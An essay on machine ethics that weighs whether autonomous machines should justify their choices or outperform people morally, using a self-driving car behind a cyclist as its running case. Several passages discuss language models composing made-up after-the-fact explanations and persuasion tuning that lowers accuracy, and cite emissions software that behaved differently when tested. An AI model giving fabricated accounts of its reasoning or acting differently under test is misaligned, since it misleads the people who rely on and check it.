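# Should autonomous machines justify their decisions or be morally superior?

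## The two demands on autonomous machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways. Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* distinguishes it from the ethics of the people who use machines. Autonomous machines here are those that carry out a task without a person approving each step. The usual examples are self-driving cars, robots that look after the elderly and, more recently, language models. Some writers want reasons for a machine's choices that other people can check, while others want machines that judge or behave better than people do. Many want both and do not always distinguish the two demands.

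Suppose a self-driving car is taking a passenger to work for a meeting. On a two-way road with a solid double line, it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The law forbids crossing the line and no safe passing place is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The case is based on a real drive, also used in *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software met a cyclist on such a road and stayed behind. The stakes are modest. In a simulation reported in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a car that stayed behind the cyclist reached its goal in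 35 seconds. A car that followed for 11 seconds and then overtook took only 18 seconds in total, but briefly broke the rule to keep right.

When an autonomous car decides whether to pass a cyclist, one critic asks its makers which facts counted for and against passing, and why the cyclist's safety outweighed the passenger's need to get to a meeting, or the other way round. Another critic only wants to know whether the car chooses better than a human driver would in its place.

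The demand for justification is that, for any morally significant choice, the machine or the people answerable for it must be able to state the normative reasons that make the choice right, or at least permissible, in a form that others can examine and dispute. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. For example, an empty lane counts for passing, and a blind bend ahead counts against it. An account of what merely caused the choice, such as a sensor reading or a line of code, is an explanation and does not meet the demand by itself. The stated reasons should also be faithful, meaning that they actually produced the choice.

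Anyone who demands that a machine be morally superior to people has to name the moral standard it should meet better than they do. "Better" might mean injuring fewer cyclists or dividing risk more fairly between cyclists and passengers, and a car could do better than human drivers on one measure and worse on the other. They also have to say which people the machine is compared with, since it is easier to do better than the average driver than a careful one.

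A machine can meet both demands, either one, or neither. Suppose the moral standard is how few cyclists are injured. A car that waits for a clear view, passes wide and logs the facts that decided its action meets both demands if cars of its make also injure fewer cyclists than human drivers do. A car that never crosses a solid line might meet only the demand for justification. Its makers can explain that the law forbids crossing, that the cyclist is safer with nobody squeezing past, and that a late passenger is the lesser harm. This justification is open to dispute, but they can give it even if their cars injure as many cyclists as human drivers do. A neural network that turns camera images straight into steering might meet only the demand for superiority. Its cars might injure half as many cyclists as human drivers do, even though nobody at the company can explain why a car chose to pass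 or hang back. A similar network trained to copy ordinary drivers, including their close passes, would meet neither demand.

Evidence that a car meets one demand therefore does little to show whether it meets the other. The critic who cares about results would ask for the usual measures of automated driving, such as collision rates and how far a car's path departs from a reference path. Suryana and colleagues argue in *CARE-Drive* that these measures do not show whether a decision reflected the considerations a person would think relevant, because several manoeuvres can be equally safe and still differ on that point. A fluent explanation does not show this either. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, can recommend a manoeuvre and give reasons for it, but the reasons may be a rationalisation composed after the choice.

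### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes morally relevant features of a situation into account when it acts. Writers disagree about how much that requires. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reserve the term for machines that take in information from their surroundings, make ethical judgements and act on them in new and complex situations, with no human input at the time. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, also include machines merely designed to avoid unethical consequences.

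Both groups use a classification that James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sets out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The weakest kind, an ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. For example, a cash machine pays out the right sum, and a warning device alerts pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, whereas the cash machine acts only according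 to ethics. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are about something).

On this scheme, a car with a hard-coded ban on crossing solid lines is an implicit agent. A car that represents the cyclist's safety, the traffic law and the passenger's time as separate considerations, and weighs them anew on each road, is an explicit agent. Formosa and Ryan give a cruder example of an explicit agent, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane when a crash is inevitable and swerves towards the lane with the fewest, on the principle that this maximises total happiness. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version already, but treat whether anyone should build it as a separate question. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit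 agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

Readers of Moor have disagreed about which kind of agent can justify its judgements. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, attribute this ability to full agents, while *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* attributes it to explicit ones. Moor's definitions do not quite settle the matter, since justification comes up only in a passing remark about full agents. Moor is clearer about how to test explicit agents. One could compare a robot's decisions with those of people, or ask the robot to justify its decisions and assess the answers. Moor thinks the second method is more credible because people so often disagree about ethics. On this test, a robot has shown its competence in some area once it can give persuasive justifications "comparable to or better than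 those of good human ethical decision-makers".

That test joins the two demands, since the robot must give reasons and those reasons must meet the standard of good human beings. But a machine might pass it by arguing persuasively for a choice that it reached in some other way. Passing the test also does not give a robot the right to decide. Moor remarks that a person may justifiably prefer to choose her own next meal, even if a robot is competent to choose it for her. The case for letting a machine decide is stronger where people have done badly. Moor's example is the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina, which a robot might handle more competently and with less bias.

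Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, point out that "ethical" has two meanings in Moor's scheme. An "implicit ethical agent" behaves acceptably, unlike an unethical machine such as a cash machine built to steal bank details. An "explicit ethical agent" reasons about ethics, unlike a machine that does no such reasoning, such as a car with seat belts. Cave and colleagues prefer to call the first ethical alignment and the second a capacity for ethical reasoning, which comes in degrees. In their example, a device that estimates a patient's blood sugar from camera images and offers insulin once the level reaches a fixed threshold has a hard factual problem to solve but a trivial ethical one. A care robot that has to work out when protecting a patient's health outweighs respecting the patient's wishes has a hard ethical problem.

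Alignment and ethical reasoning are similar to the two demands but distinct from them. Alignment requires a machine to behave acceptably, but not better than people. A machine could also reason about ethics at length without giving anyone an account they could check.

### The field and the dispute over building such machines

The term "machine ethics" dates from a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, but the field took shape at a symposium that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in autumn 2005. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) lists some of the work presented there, including a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions, a way of mechanising the logic of obligation, and a learning model that handled informed consent using prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides them. Moor first published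 the four kinds in the same journal issue. In 2009 Wallach and Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on how one might teach robots right from wrong. By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines.

As early as 2008, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots should remain in the service of their owners and that designers should deliberately avoid making them moral agents. But the dispute over whether to build artificial moral agents at all began in earnest with van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018). In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they rejected every reason machine ethicists had offered and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. Their central point is that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without taking over a moral role. Corti, an AI system that listens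 to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its finding to a human operator, who decides what to do. Lawnmowers and lift doors can also hurt people, and engineers addressed that danger with guards and sensors.

Both demands come up in the reasons for building moral machines that van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject. Machine ethicists had promised that such machines would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that anyone who asks the public to trust a hidden algorithm must first open it to scrutiny. Machine ethicists had also promised that the machines would reason about morality better than humans do, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone has a standard by which to show this.

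The eight contributors to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues responded individually and agreed on little beyond the value of the research. Alan Winfield remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Fabio Fossa makes probably the best point against the Corti example. If a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, then handing the whole task to an autonomous machine hands over that part as well. With Corti, an operator still makes the decision, but a self-driving car behind a cyclist has no operator. Formosa and Ryan also defend building artificial moral agents, but want the debate to address which agents, in which settings and for which purposes, instead of reaching blanket verdicts.

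A moratorium on machines with ethical reasoning would not remove either demand. A car without such reasoning still has to wait or pass. People can still ask its makers why it did one or the other, and its record will still be better or worse than that of human drivers.

### Why cars became the main case

Allen and colleagues opened their 2006 article with driverless trains, where machines have to make split-second decisions with lives at stake. Cars have the same problem in a less orderly setting. Ben Byford, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, observes that the speed and the amount of data leave no time for a considered human decision, and that expecting passengers to stay alert during a ride may be too optimistic. It may even be safer never to hand control back to them. The cyclist scene leaves time to consult the passenger, but a commute contains many such choices,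 and a passenger who had to approve them all would more or less be driving. If a car comes round the bend during the overtaking manoeuvre, there is no time to ask.

Cars also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as cyclists and oncoming drivers. By contrast, the passenger chose to get in, and a patient can usually turn a care robot away. Any decision about how a car behaves divides the danger between the people inside it and the people outside, as it did before cars drove themselves. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, mention European Union rules that moved some of the risk from pedestrians to vehicle occupants by regulating bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles.

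A human driver decides on the spot, by experience and feel, whereas the makers of an automated car fix its behaviour beforehand, by writing rules or by training a network, for instance to imitate recorded human driving. Suryana and colleagues stress in their interview study that the makers must settle the trade-off systematically for all their vehicles. This strengthens both critics' arguments. A company that had months to decide cannot claim, as a driver fairly can, that there was no time to think. A bad rule also endangers cyclists wherever the fleet goes, rather than only along one careless driver's route.

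Much of the writing on car ethics has dealt with crashes and whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians. The model is the trolley problem, introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Gibea and Uszkai, drawing on a 2018 paper by Himmelreich, think such cases are a poor guide for engineers. Trolley cases stipulate outcomes that a real car could only estimate as probabilities, and they leave out the law. Nearly all the situations automated cars meet are more mundane, such as a left turn across traffic or a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility.

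The mundane cases are not morally easier. Suryana and colleagues point out that in the emergencies covered by United Nations guidelines for automated vehicles, everyone gains if the car avoids the collision. When the car is behind the cyclist, overtaking suits the passenger and anyone waiting behind, but may make the cyclist less safe. Whoever sets the car's behaviour has to decide how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable.

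## What a justification is and how it differs from an explanation

Suppose the car follows the cyclist for 11 seconds, then crosses the solid line and passes. The cyclist complains to the manufacturer and asks why. The manufacturer could give four different accounts of the decision.

An explanation of why a self-driving car passed a cyclist would give the cause. The cameras registered no oncoming vehicle, the planning software scored "pass" above "follow", and a motor turned the steering. A full causal account would include facts that nobody would use to justify the decision, such as that the score for "pass" would have been lower if the cyclist had worn a darker jacket.

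Another explanation would give the reason the system acted on, meaning the consideration represented in the software that decided its choice. In this car, it might be the passenger's delay. The planner adds a penalty for every second lost, and after 11 seconds the total exceeded the penalty for crossing the line.

The manufacturer could instead cite a normative reason. The opposite lane was empty, and the road was visible far enough ahead for the car to finish the pass with a wide gap. These facts counted in favour of passing whether or not the software used them.

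Finally, the manufacturer may have fitted a language model that generates an account after each manoeuvre. The account given to the cyclist is that the car passed so that nobody would feel pressed from behind. If nothing in the planner represented the cyclist's comfort, this reason was made up afterwards.

In a well-designed car, the reason the car acts on is also a good normative reason. A made-up story can cite a good normative reason too, which makes it hard to spot. A cyclist who believes the story about comfort may be right that passing was acceptable that morning, but will wrongly predict what the car does next week, when the passenger is just as late and the lane is less clear.

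To justify the pass, the manufacturer has to show that the lane was empty and also why that fact and the passenger's delay outweigh the traffic law and the added risk to the cyclist. If the manufacturer claims to defend the car's own choice as well as the outcome, the reasons it gives must also be the ones that led the car to pass.

Some machines may not act on reasons at all. Many philosophers treat normative reasons as facts, but the reasons a person acts on as mental states. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, adds that reasons must have content, so a machine's states would have to be about something. A planner with a variable for the passenger's delay may meet this condition. In a network that turns camera images directly into steering, people may be able to identify only causes. Even when people know what a machine's output means, they may still lack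 a justification. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a system called SmartCredit that classes a mortgage applicant, Lucie, as high risk. They admit that working out what the output means falls far short of telling Lucie why she is high risk.

Asking the machine does not remove the difficulty. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a machine's report on its own states is evidence of them only if the report is about that machine in particular and depends on the states it describes. None of the machines studied in the paper met both conditions. The story about the cyclist's comfort fails the second, because the language model would have told it no matter what the planner had weighed.

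### Justifying a rule and justifying a single act

The manufacturer might reply to the cyclist by defending its general policy on overtaking, which is different from defending this particular pass. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, gives the example of seat belts. The law rightly requires them because their general benefits outweigh the drawbacks, even though in some accidents a person who died wearing a belt would arguably have survived without it.

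The makers of a self-driving car can defend a rule never to cross a solid line by saying that it is lawful, easy to test and safer than letting software guess what lies beyond a bend. The same rule will keep the car crawling behind a cyclist on a long, straight, empty road. The makers can still justify having the rule, and perhaps sticking to it in that case, even though waiting there helps no one. A reckless rule can also produce a harmless act. For example, a car that overtakes whenever its passenger is late will sometimes do so on a clear road.

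Statistics about a group raise the same problem. Indurkhya (2019), in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, discusses the legal scholar Starr's objections to sentencing offenders using actuarial tables. The tables estimate the average reoffending rate of people who share the defendant's characteristics, but what one defendant will do is much more uncertain. A judge also needs to know how a longer sentence would change the risk, which the tables leave out. Likewise, a low collision rate for overtaking on country roads supports a policy of overtaking there, but it doesn't show the cyclist why it was reasonable to pass on this road at that moment. To show that, the makers need reasons for the policy and evidence that its conditions held, such as a record of the empty lane.

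### Why good behaviour may not be enough for trust

If a car always behaved well, it might seem pointless to ask for its reasons. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, disagree. They do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous systems act on incomplete information, so even a well-designed one will sometimes do something that turns out to be wrong.
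2. People around it see what it does, but not what information it had or how it weighed that information.
3. From behaviour alone, they therefore cannot tell a reasonable choice from a malfunction, or a malfunction from misconduct by the makers.
4. People are justified in trusting a system only if they have some way of telling these apart.
5. So good behaviour alone, even the best possible, does not give people justified trust.
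6. An understandable account of the system's reasons can fill the gap.

They conclude that machine ethics requires explainability, the ability to make a system's decisions understandable to the people concerned. Without it, they think, nobody could promote even beneficial machines in good conscience.

Their example is a hospital robot that serves three patients in separate rooms and has to return to a charging station before its battery runs out. A patient's call may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. The designers withhold the call's priority from the robot because patients might otherwise call everything urgent, so the robot has to rely on probabilities. For each task the patient might want done, the robot looks up the principles that apply and the options they permit. Each principle supports its options with a strength equal to the task's probability times the principle's importance.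 The robot adds up the support for each option, adds the option's expected utility (how well it serves the robot's ordinary goals on average), and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the robot's battery is too low for it to answer a call and still get back to the charger. One principle, with importance 10, requires the robot to answer urgent calls. Another, with importance 1, requires it to recharge when the call is minor. If there is a 20% chance that the patient needs resuscitation, the support for answering is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the support for recharging is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the chance is 5%, the support is 0.5 for answering and 0.95 for recharging. Unless expected utility reverses this, the robot leaves for the charger, and in one such case out of twenty it leaves a patient who needed resuscitation.

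The robot stores these arguments and their weights, so a person can work through them and independently reach the same result. Baum and colleagues accept that this design cannot guarantee that the robot will try to save a life whenever there is the slightest hope. Their claim that the robot's behaviour is always justifiable, even if the robot may not be verifiably ethical, is too strong. The stored arguments accurately record what the robot acted on, but whether it was right to leave depends on whether 10 to 1 was a defensible ratio. The design's advantage is that a critic can find the ratio and dispute it. Baum and colleagues think that engineers might reconstruct the arguments behind a learned black box's decision afterwards, but they warn that the result might not reflect the true reasons.

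The weakest part of the general argument is the claim that behaviour is no basis for trust. A regulator with records of a million calls has far more evidence about the robot than a visitor who sees it turn away once. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take a strict view of what machines can tell people, yet they allow that it may be enough if a person of proven judgement has observed a machine to be reliable over time. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists can take responsibility for AI systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect, so trust does not require full transparency.

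In reply, Baum and colleagues could point to their own example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars had a good record in the laboratory because their software recognised the test and behaved differently on the road. A track record supports trust only in conditions like those it comes from, and an account of how the software decided would have exposed the trick. But measuring emissions on the road did expose it, and those measurements are also evidence about behaviour. The argument therefore shows that a few good actions are not enough for trust and that reasons can help, but not that machine ethics always needs explainability. Baum and colleagues call explainability only "at least one feasible supplement".

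In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) sets machine ethics the goal of making machines' behaviour at least slightly more morally desirable. Speith thinks this is worth doing even without explanations, but that explanations strengthen the case for it. They help engineers find the fault when a machine behaves badly and make it easier to say who was responsible. They also help people keep control of decisions and may even teach them something about morality.

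Most of this is plausible, but different benefits require different kinds of account. Engineers looking for a broken sensor need to know the cause, as did the critics of an Amazon recruitment tool that Speith describes in the earlier book. The developers had removed direct references to gender, but the tool still marked women down because their choice of words and their hobbies served as a substitute for gender. Tracing the cause was useful because the cause was no reason to reject anyone. But a person who hopes to learn about morality from a machine needs normative reasons, which a list of causes would not provide.

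Speith also expects explanations to make people more willing to accept machines, though even a made-up explanation might do that. In the book, onlookers see a care robot turn away from a dying patient. The robot then explains that its battery would not have lasted and that it had gone to call a doctor. Speith thinks this should restore their confidence. It should if the explanation is true, but onlookers who cannot check the battery know only that it is plausible. Speith concedes that an honest explanation can also reduce acceptance, for example by revealing principles that people condemn, but does not consider this a loss, since the aim is well-calibrated acceptance. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer, Speith and colleagues (2021) likewise argue for engineering systems to be trustworthy, which is different from getting people to trust them.

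### Persuasive reasons and checkable ones

Indurkhya puts more emphasis on acceptance, and starts with triage, the sorting of patients by who will benefit most from immediate care. Triage began in the Napoleonic wars, and doctors have since turned it into step-by-step procedures that healthcare staff with less training can apply quickly. Indurkhya observes that once the medical profession has accepted such a procedure, staff do not have to agonise over each case, even that of a wounded soldier who is crying for help and cannot be saved. But people are reluctant to accept the result when a machine runs an algorithm that makes moral choices.

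Indurkhya concludes that machines need justifications that people find psychologically compelling. A logical explanation may not be enough, so designers should study what persuades people, including factors that seem irrational, and build it into the machine's explanations. Mycin, an early medical program, is a loose precedent because its designers found that it lacked explanations and added them in a later version.

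The comparison is suggestive, but Indurkhya supports it with examples, not with an experiment in which staff and a machine apply the same triage rule. The examples can also be interpreted in other ways. Starr's objections to actuarial sentencing are about fairness, and a more compelling explanation would not answer them. In triage, staff apply the rule with the backing of their profession. People may be reluctant to accept the same rule from a machine because they cannot see who would be responsible.

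A persuasive reason can also be a bad one. If designers tune a car's explanations for acceptance, and passengers accept anything that mentions safety, the car will mention safety after every pass, even when the pass was too close. This is a real danger with language models. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Designers also can't count on users to catch the errors. In another experiment that Jülich cites, on political search queries, adding cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

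Jülich's proposal defines "checkable" fairly exactly. A machine should give a flat yes or no to a high-stakes public question only if it can show grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". Suppose a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet minister engaged in serious corruption. The citizen may accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, but still ask why corruption counts as serious only from $500,000. Jülich wants the grounds laid out so that people can challenge the evidence, the way the chatbot broke the question down, or the standard it applied. The chatbot's general reliability does not meet this demand, because it applies to a whole class of answers and gives no ground for this one. Genuine sources meet it only if they support the verdict under the stated standard.

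For the cyclist, the evidence would be the record of the oncoming lane. The manufacturer would also have to disclose how it defines a safe pass, say as a clear view for the whole manoeuvre and a gap of a metre and a half. The standard would be how much extra risk the manufacturer lets a car impose to save a passenger's time. The reason may still be a bad one, but the cyclist can check it. Jülich's rule is about speech and does not carry over directly to driving, since staying behind the cyclist because the case is undetermined is still a choice. But a manufacturer could apply the rule to what it tells people afterwards, and refuse to call a pass justified when it has no record of the grounds.

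### Whether a machine can justify anything

Some philosophers think that no machine can give a justification, even if people can check its output. Sparrow and Flenady argue that giving a reason is an act, and that only someone who can answer for the act can perform it. They take this from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits a person to defending it with further reasons and to acting accordingly. For example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but does not try to grab a favourite toy and flee, has not understood what the words commit a speaker to.

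Sparrow and Flenady add to this the common view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. They hold this view because they think talk of remorse and punishment makes no sense for a thing without an expressive face and body, but they say their argument would work with any other reason for it. If both premises are right, machines cannot assert anything or give testimony, and their output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the "testimony gap". It corresponds to the "responsibility gap", philosophers' term for cases where a machine does harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

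Sparrow and Flenady also use another of Brandom's examples, which shows that "worthless" is too strong. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red is not reporting anything, but a listener who knows how reliable the parrot is can still infer that something red is nearby, much as one reads a thermometer. They accept this but insist that the listener is responsible for the inference. If the inference is wrong, "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification. To justify the belief, the listener has to give reasons for relying on the machine.

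Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, replies from within Brandom's theory that an AI system belongs among those who reason if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its neural network is. Against this, Sparrow and Flenady say that ChatGPT can sometimes report that whatever is red is coloured, but it cannot stop when a light turns red, or bear responsibility if it fails to. A self-driving car does stop at red lights, so a car that also talks would answer the first half of this objection. It still could not bear responsibility, but the dispute is about whether a player in the game must be able to. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma: either chatbots do not really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

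A better reply is to grant that machines cannot be responsible but deny that this settles whether their output can justify anything. Jülich, answering Sparrow and Flenady, separates grounds from responsibility. If normative reasons are facts, an empty lane counts in favour of passing no matter who or what points it out. When a machine's output directs people to facts they can check for themselves, they do not have to trust the machine, and its standing as a speaker hardly matters. The hospital robot's stored arguments work this way, since anyone can redo the sum.

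This reply succeeds only as far as people can check the justification. The cyclist can look up the traffic law and measure the road, but cannot go back to see whether the lane was empty. Everyone depends on the car's sensors for that, and on someone who can vouch for them. A machine also cannot take over the job of defending a weight such as 10 to 1, or the amount of risk a cyclist should bear. Jülich leaves that job to the institutions that set such standards.

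The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to vouch for a car's explanations. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses the idea that a machine can assert things by proxy, as a daughter may speak on behalf of her father. On the version it examines most favourably, this works only where a person or organisation has deployed the machine to speak for it and has endorsed its output in advance. A manufacturer could do that for its cars. Sparrow and Flenady warn against forcing the role on someone who cannot fill it, such as an engineer who has no idea how the network reached its decision. Willingness to take the role is not enough either, because in Jülich's view accepting responsibility does not supply the grounds. For example, a manufacturer could promise to compensate every injured cyclist without telling any of them why the car pulled out.

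## Why people might be owed reasons, and what that costs

A manufacturer that has compensated an injured cyclist may still morally owe the cyclist a justification, whatever the law requires. Four arguments support the view that it does. They differ on what the manufacturer has to justify, which affects how much safety it would make sense to give up for a justification.

### Risk that nobody agreed to

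The simplest argument starts from the cyclist's position:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk without their consent owes them reasons why the risk is acceptable.
2. Self-driving cars expose cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers to such a risk.
3. The makers decide how the cars behave, and so how much risk each of these people bears.
4. So the makers owe these people reasons for how the cars behave.

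Premise 1 sounds right for a neighbour who stores explosives. But ordinary drivers put cyclists at risk every day, and nobody expects each of them to explain why. They owe cyclists care, and compensation if they are careless. A critic can say that carmakers likewise owe people safe cars and nothing more. The critic might also accept premise 1 but point out that it concerns the risk as a whole. "Our cars kill fewer people than human drivers do" is a reason for accepting that risk, and a company could give it without being able to explain any single manoeuvre.

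Philosophers debating a right to explanation face the same difficulty. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base such a right on trust between businesses and the people whose data they use. They reject the view that informed consent is complete once a customer has agreed. The cyclist never agreed to anything, which strengthens the complaint against the carmaker but also removes the relationship on which Kim and Routledge base the right.

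In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) distinguish several things people might mean by such a right, including a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason. They conclude that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. According to a summary by MINT Research, a group with which both are affiliated, they grant that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

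A defender of the right could reply that rights limit what decision-makers may do, and that people have a right wherever it protects a weighty and widespread interest against standing threats and imposes only a tolerable burden. The cyclist's interest in not being hit is weighty. But on this account, the right depends on how large a burden it imposes. If cars that can justify their choices hit more cyclists, the right harms the interest it is supposed to protect.

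### Rules for shared roads

A cyclist who receives a reason may still reject it. Suppose the maker explains that its cars minimise the total number of injuries, and the cyclist believes that nobody may endanger one person to benefit others. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, approach this problem through the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that citizens of a free society will always be divided between reasonable but incompatible religions and moral philosophies. Public reason is the requirement that rules binding everyone rest on grounds that people of differing moral views can accept. Applied to cars, the argument runs as follows:

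1. Self-driving cars put people's lives and bodies at risk, so a liberal democracy has to regulate how they behave.
2. Regulation that affects such basic rights is legitimate only if the state can justify it to every reasonable citizen.
3. Reasonable citizens disagree about which moral theory is correct, so a justification that relies on one theory will not do.
4. They nevertheless share enough moral commitments to settle how the cars should behave.
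5. So the state must justify its rules for the cars from those shared commitments.

Finding the commitments is partly a job for sociologists. Brändle and Schmidt then want people to fit them into the most plausible overall system, revising any that conflict. For example, people may accept both a right to mobility and a ban on imposing serious health risks on others, and at least one of these has to be weakened a little. In another example, close to the cyclist case, a car might change its path to lower the risk of hitting a cyclist, even though this raises the risk of hitting an object. One reason is that the cyclist would suffer worse injuries. Another is fairness, since the person in the car creates the danger by travelling in something fast and heavy. Utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, can accept the first reason, and people who care more about fairness can accept the second.

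Premise 4 may fail. For societies that share only a few vague principles, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding the cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. They find this unsatisfying because traffic law relies on human abilities, such as anticipating what others will do, that are hard to spell out in code. The stopgap would also waste the chance to give cars better rules than people can follow. They think deep enough disagreement might even give a society grounds to ban the cars. That worry seems exaggerated for everyday driving, because people of all moral views already live under one traffic code.

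Even if premise 4 is true, the argument is only about rules. Some philosophers go further and argue from public reason that any organisation that automates decisions should be legally required to be able to explain and justify those that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. *Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence* disputes this, arguing that public reason may require only reasons for permitting the system, which a public body could give after rigorous performance tests.

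For licensing cars, that seems right. A regulator can publish its tests and the grounds for its decision without knowing why a car hung back on a particular morning. But Brändle and Schmidt warn that if a car learns from data and nobody can trace the criteria it has picked up, nobody can be sure that these match the values people agreed on. Tests may not solve this problem, because they will reveal a mismatch only in the situations they cover.

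In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez separate politics from morality more sharply. Suppose a passenger who is late for a meeting could pay to override some of the car's safety features. The passenger faces a moral question about whether to pay, but whether anyone should have that option is a political question, which a community answers by ranking its own ends and choosing means to them. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that this approach cannot properly distinguish legitimate authority from illegitimate authority. If a community ranked punctuality above cyclists' lives, it would have answered the political question, but the cyclists could still object that the answer was unjust.

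### Machines that keep to enforceable duties

Wright (2019), in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, also looks to the law for an answer but requires less of the machine. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguished duties of right, or justice, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so someone who honours a contract purely for fear of a lawsuit has done what the law requires. The matching duty of virtue is to keep one's word because breaking it would be wrong, and no court can force anyone to have that motive. Kant counted an action as right if it leaves everyone else as free as the person acting, under laws that bind them all equally.

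Wright wants machine ethicists to build machines that fulfil duties of right, without trying to make them virtuous. Duties of right are more precise, so they should be easier to program. Virtue, unlike duties of right, also requires freely choosing a moral principle. A machine that cannot do this can only imitate virtue, and forcing a principle on a machine that can would violate its freedom. Wright's most important reason is that people may not enforce their ethical ideals on one another. A machine that acted on such ideals might start managing people's lives for their own good.

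Duties of right can conflict. Wright imagines five people illegally crossing a highway in front of a self-driving car that cannot brake in time. The car can avoid killing them only by swerving, which would kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Wright concludes that nobody may rightfully enforce either duty until a public authority has decided between them. The authority may decide either way, and the decision may differ from place to place. If makers are liable regardless of fault, Wright expects them to program the car to swerve, because compensating for one death costs less than compensating for five. If the victims' own fault bars their claims, the car will drive on and kill the five. Wright considers both legal rules legitimate.

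On this view, a car only has to conform to the law, so nobody is entitled to know its reasons. The legislature must justify the law instead, and Wright requires too little of that justification. The motorcyclist's family could fairly ask why the law treated this death as the lesser harm. The need for a decision is a reason to have some rule, but not a reason to choose this rule over the other. Public reason also requires acceptable grounds for the rule's content.

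Enforceable duties also don't cover many everyday driving decisions. A traffic code can forbid crossing a solid line and set a minimum gap for passing a cyclist, but it is less likely to specify how long a car should wait behind the cyclist before the delay justifies taking a small risk to pass.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

Engineers have a more practical argument for wanting reasons:

1. Any machine that works among people will sometimes make morally bad choices.
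2. The people it affects have a claim on its makers to find out what went wrong and correct it.
3. Nobody can reliably do that without knowing the reasons for the machine's choices.
4. So the makers owe access to those reasons, at least to whoever checks the machine.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that understanding how a machine reasons helps people predict its behaviour and diagnose its errors. They think this is especially important where values are involved. People may put up with a satnav that picks a strange route for no apparent reason, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy without explanation. To give people access to a machine's reasons, engineers might, for example, publish design documents that set out its rules, or fit a recorder that lets investigators reconstruct a decision after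 an accident.

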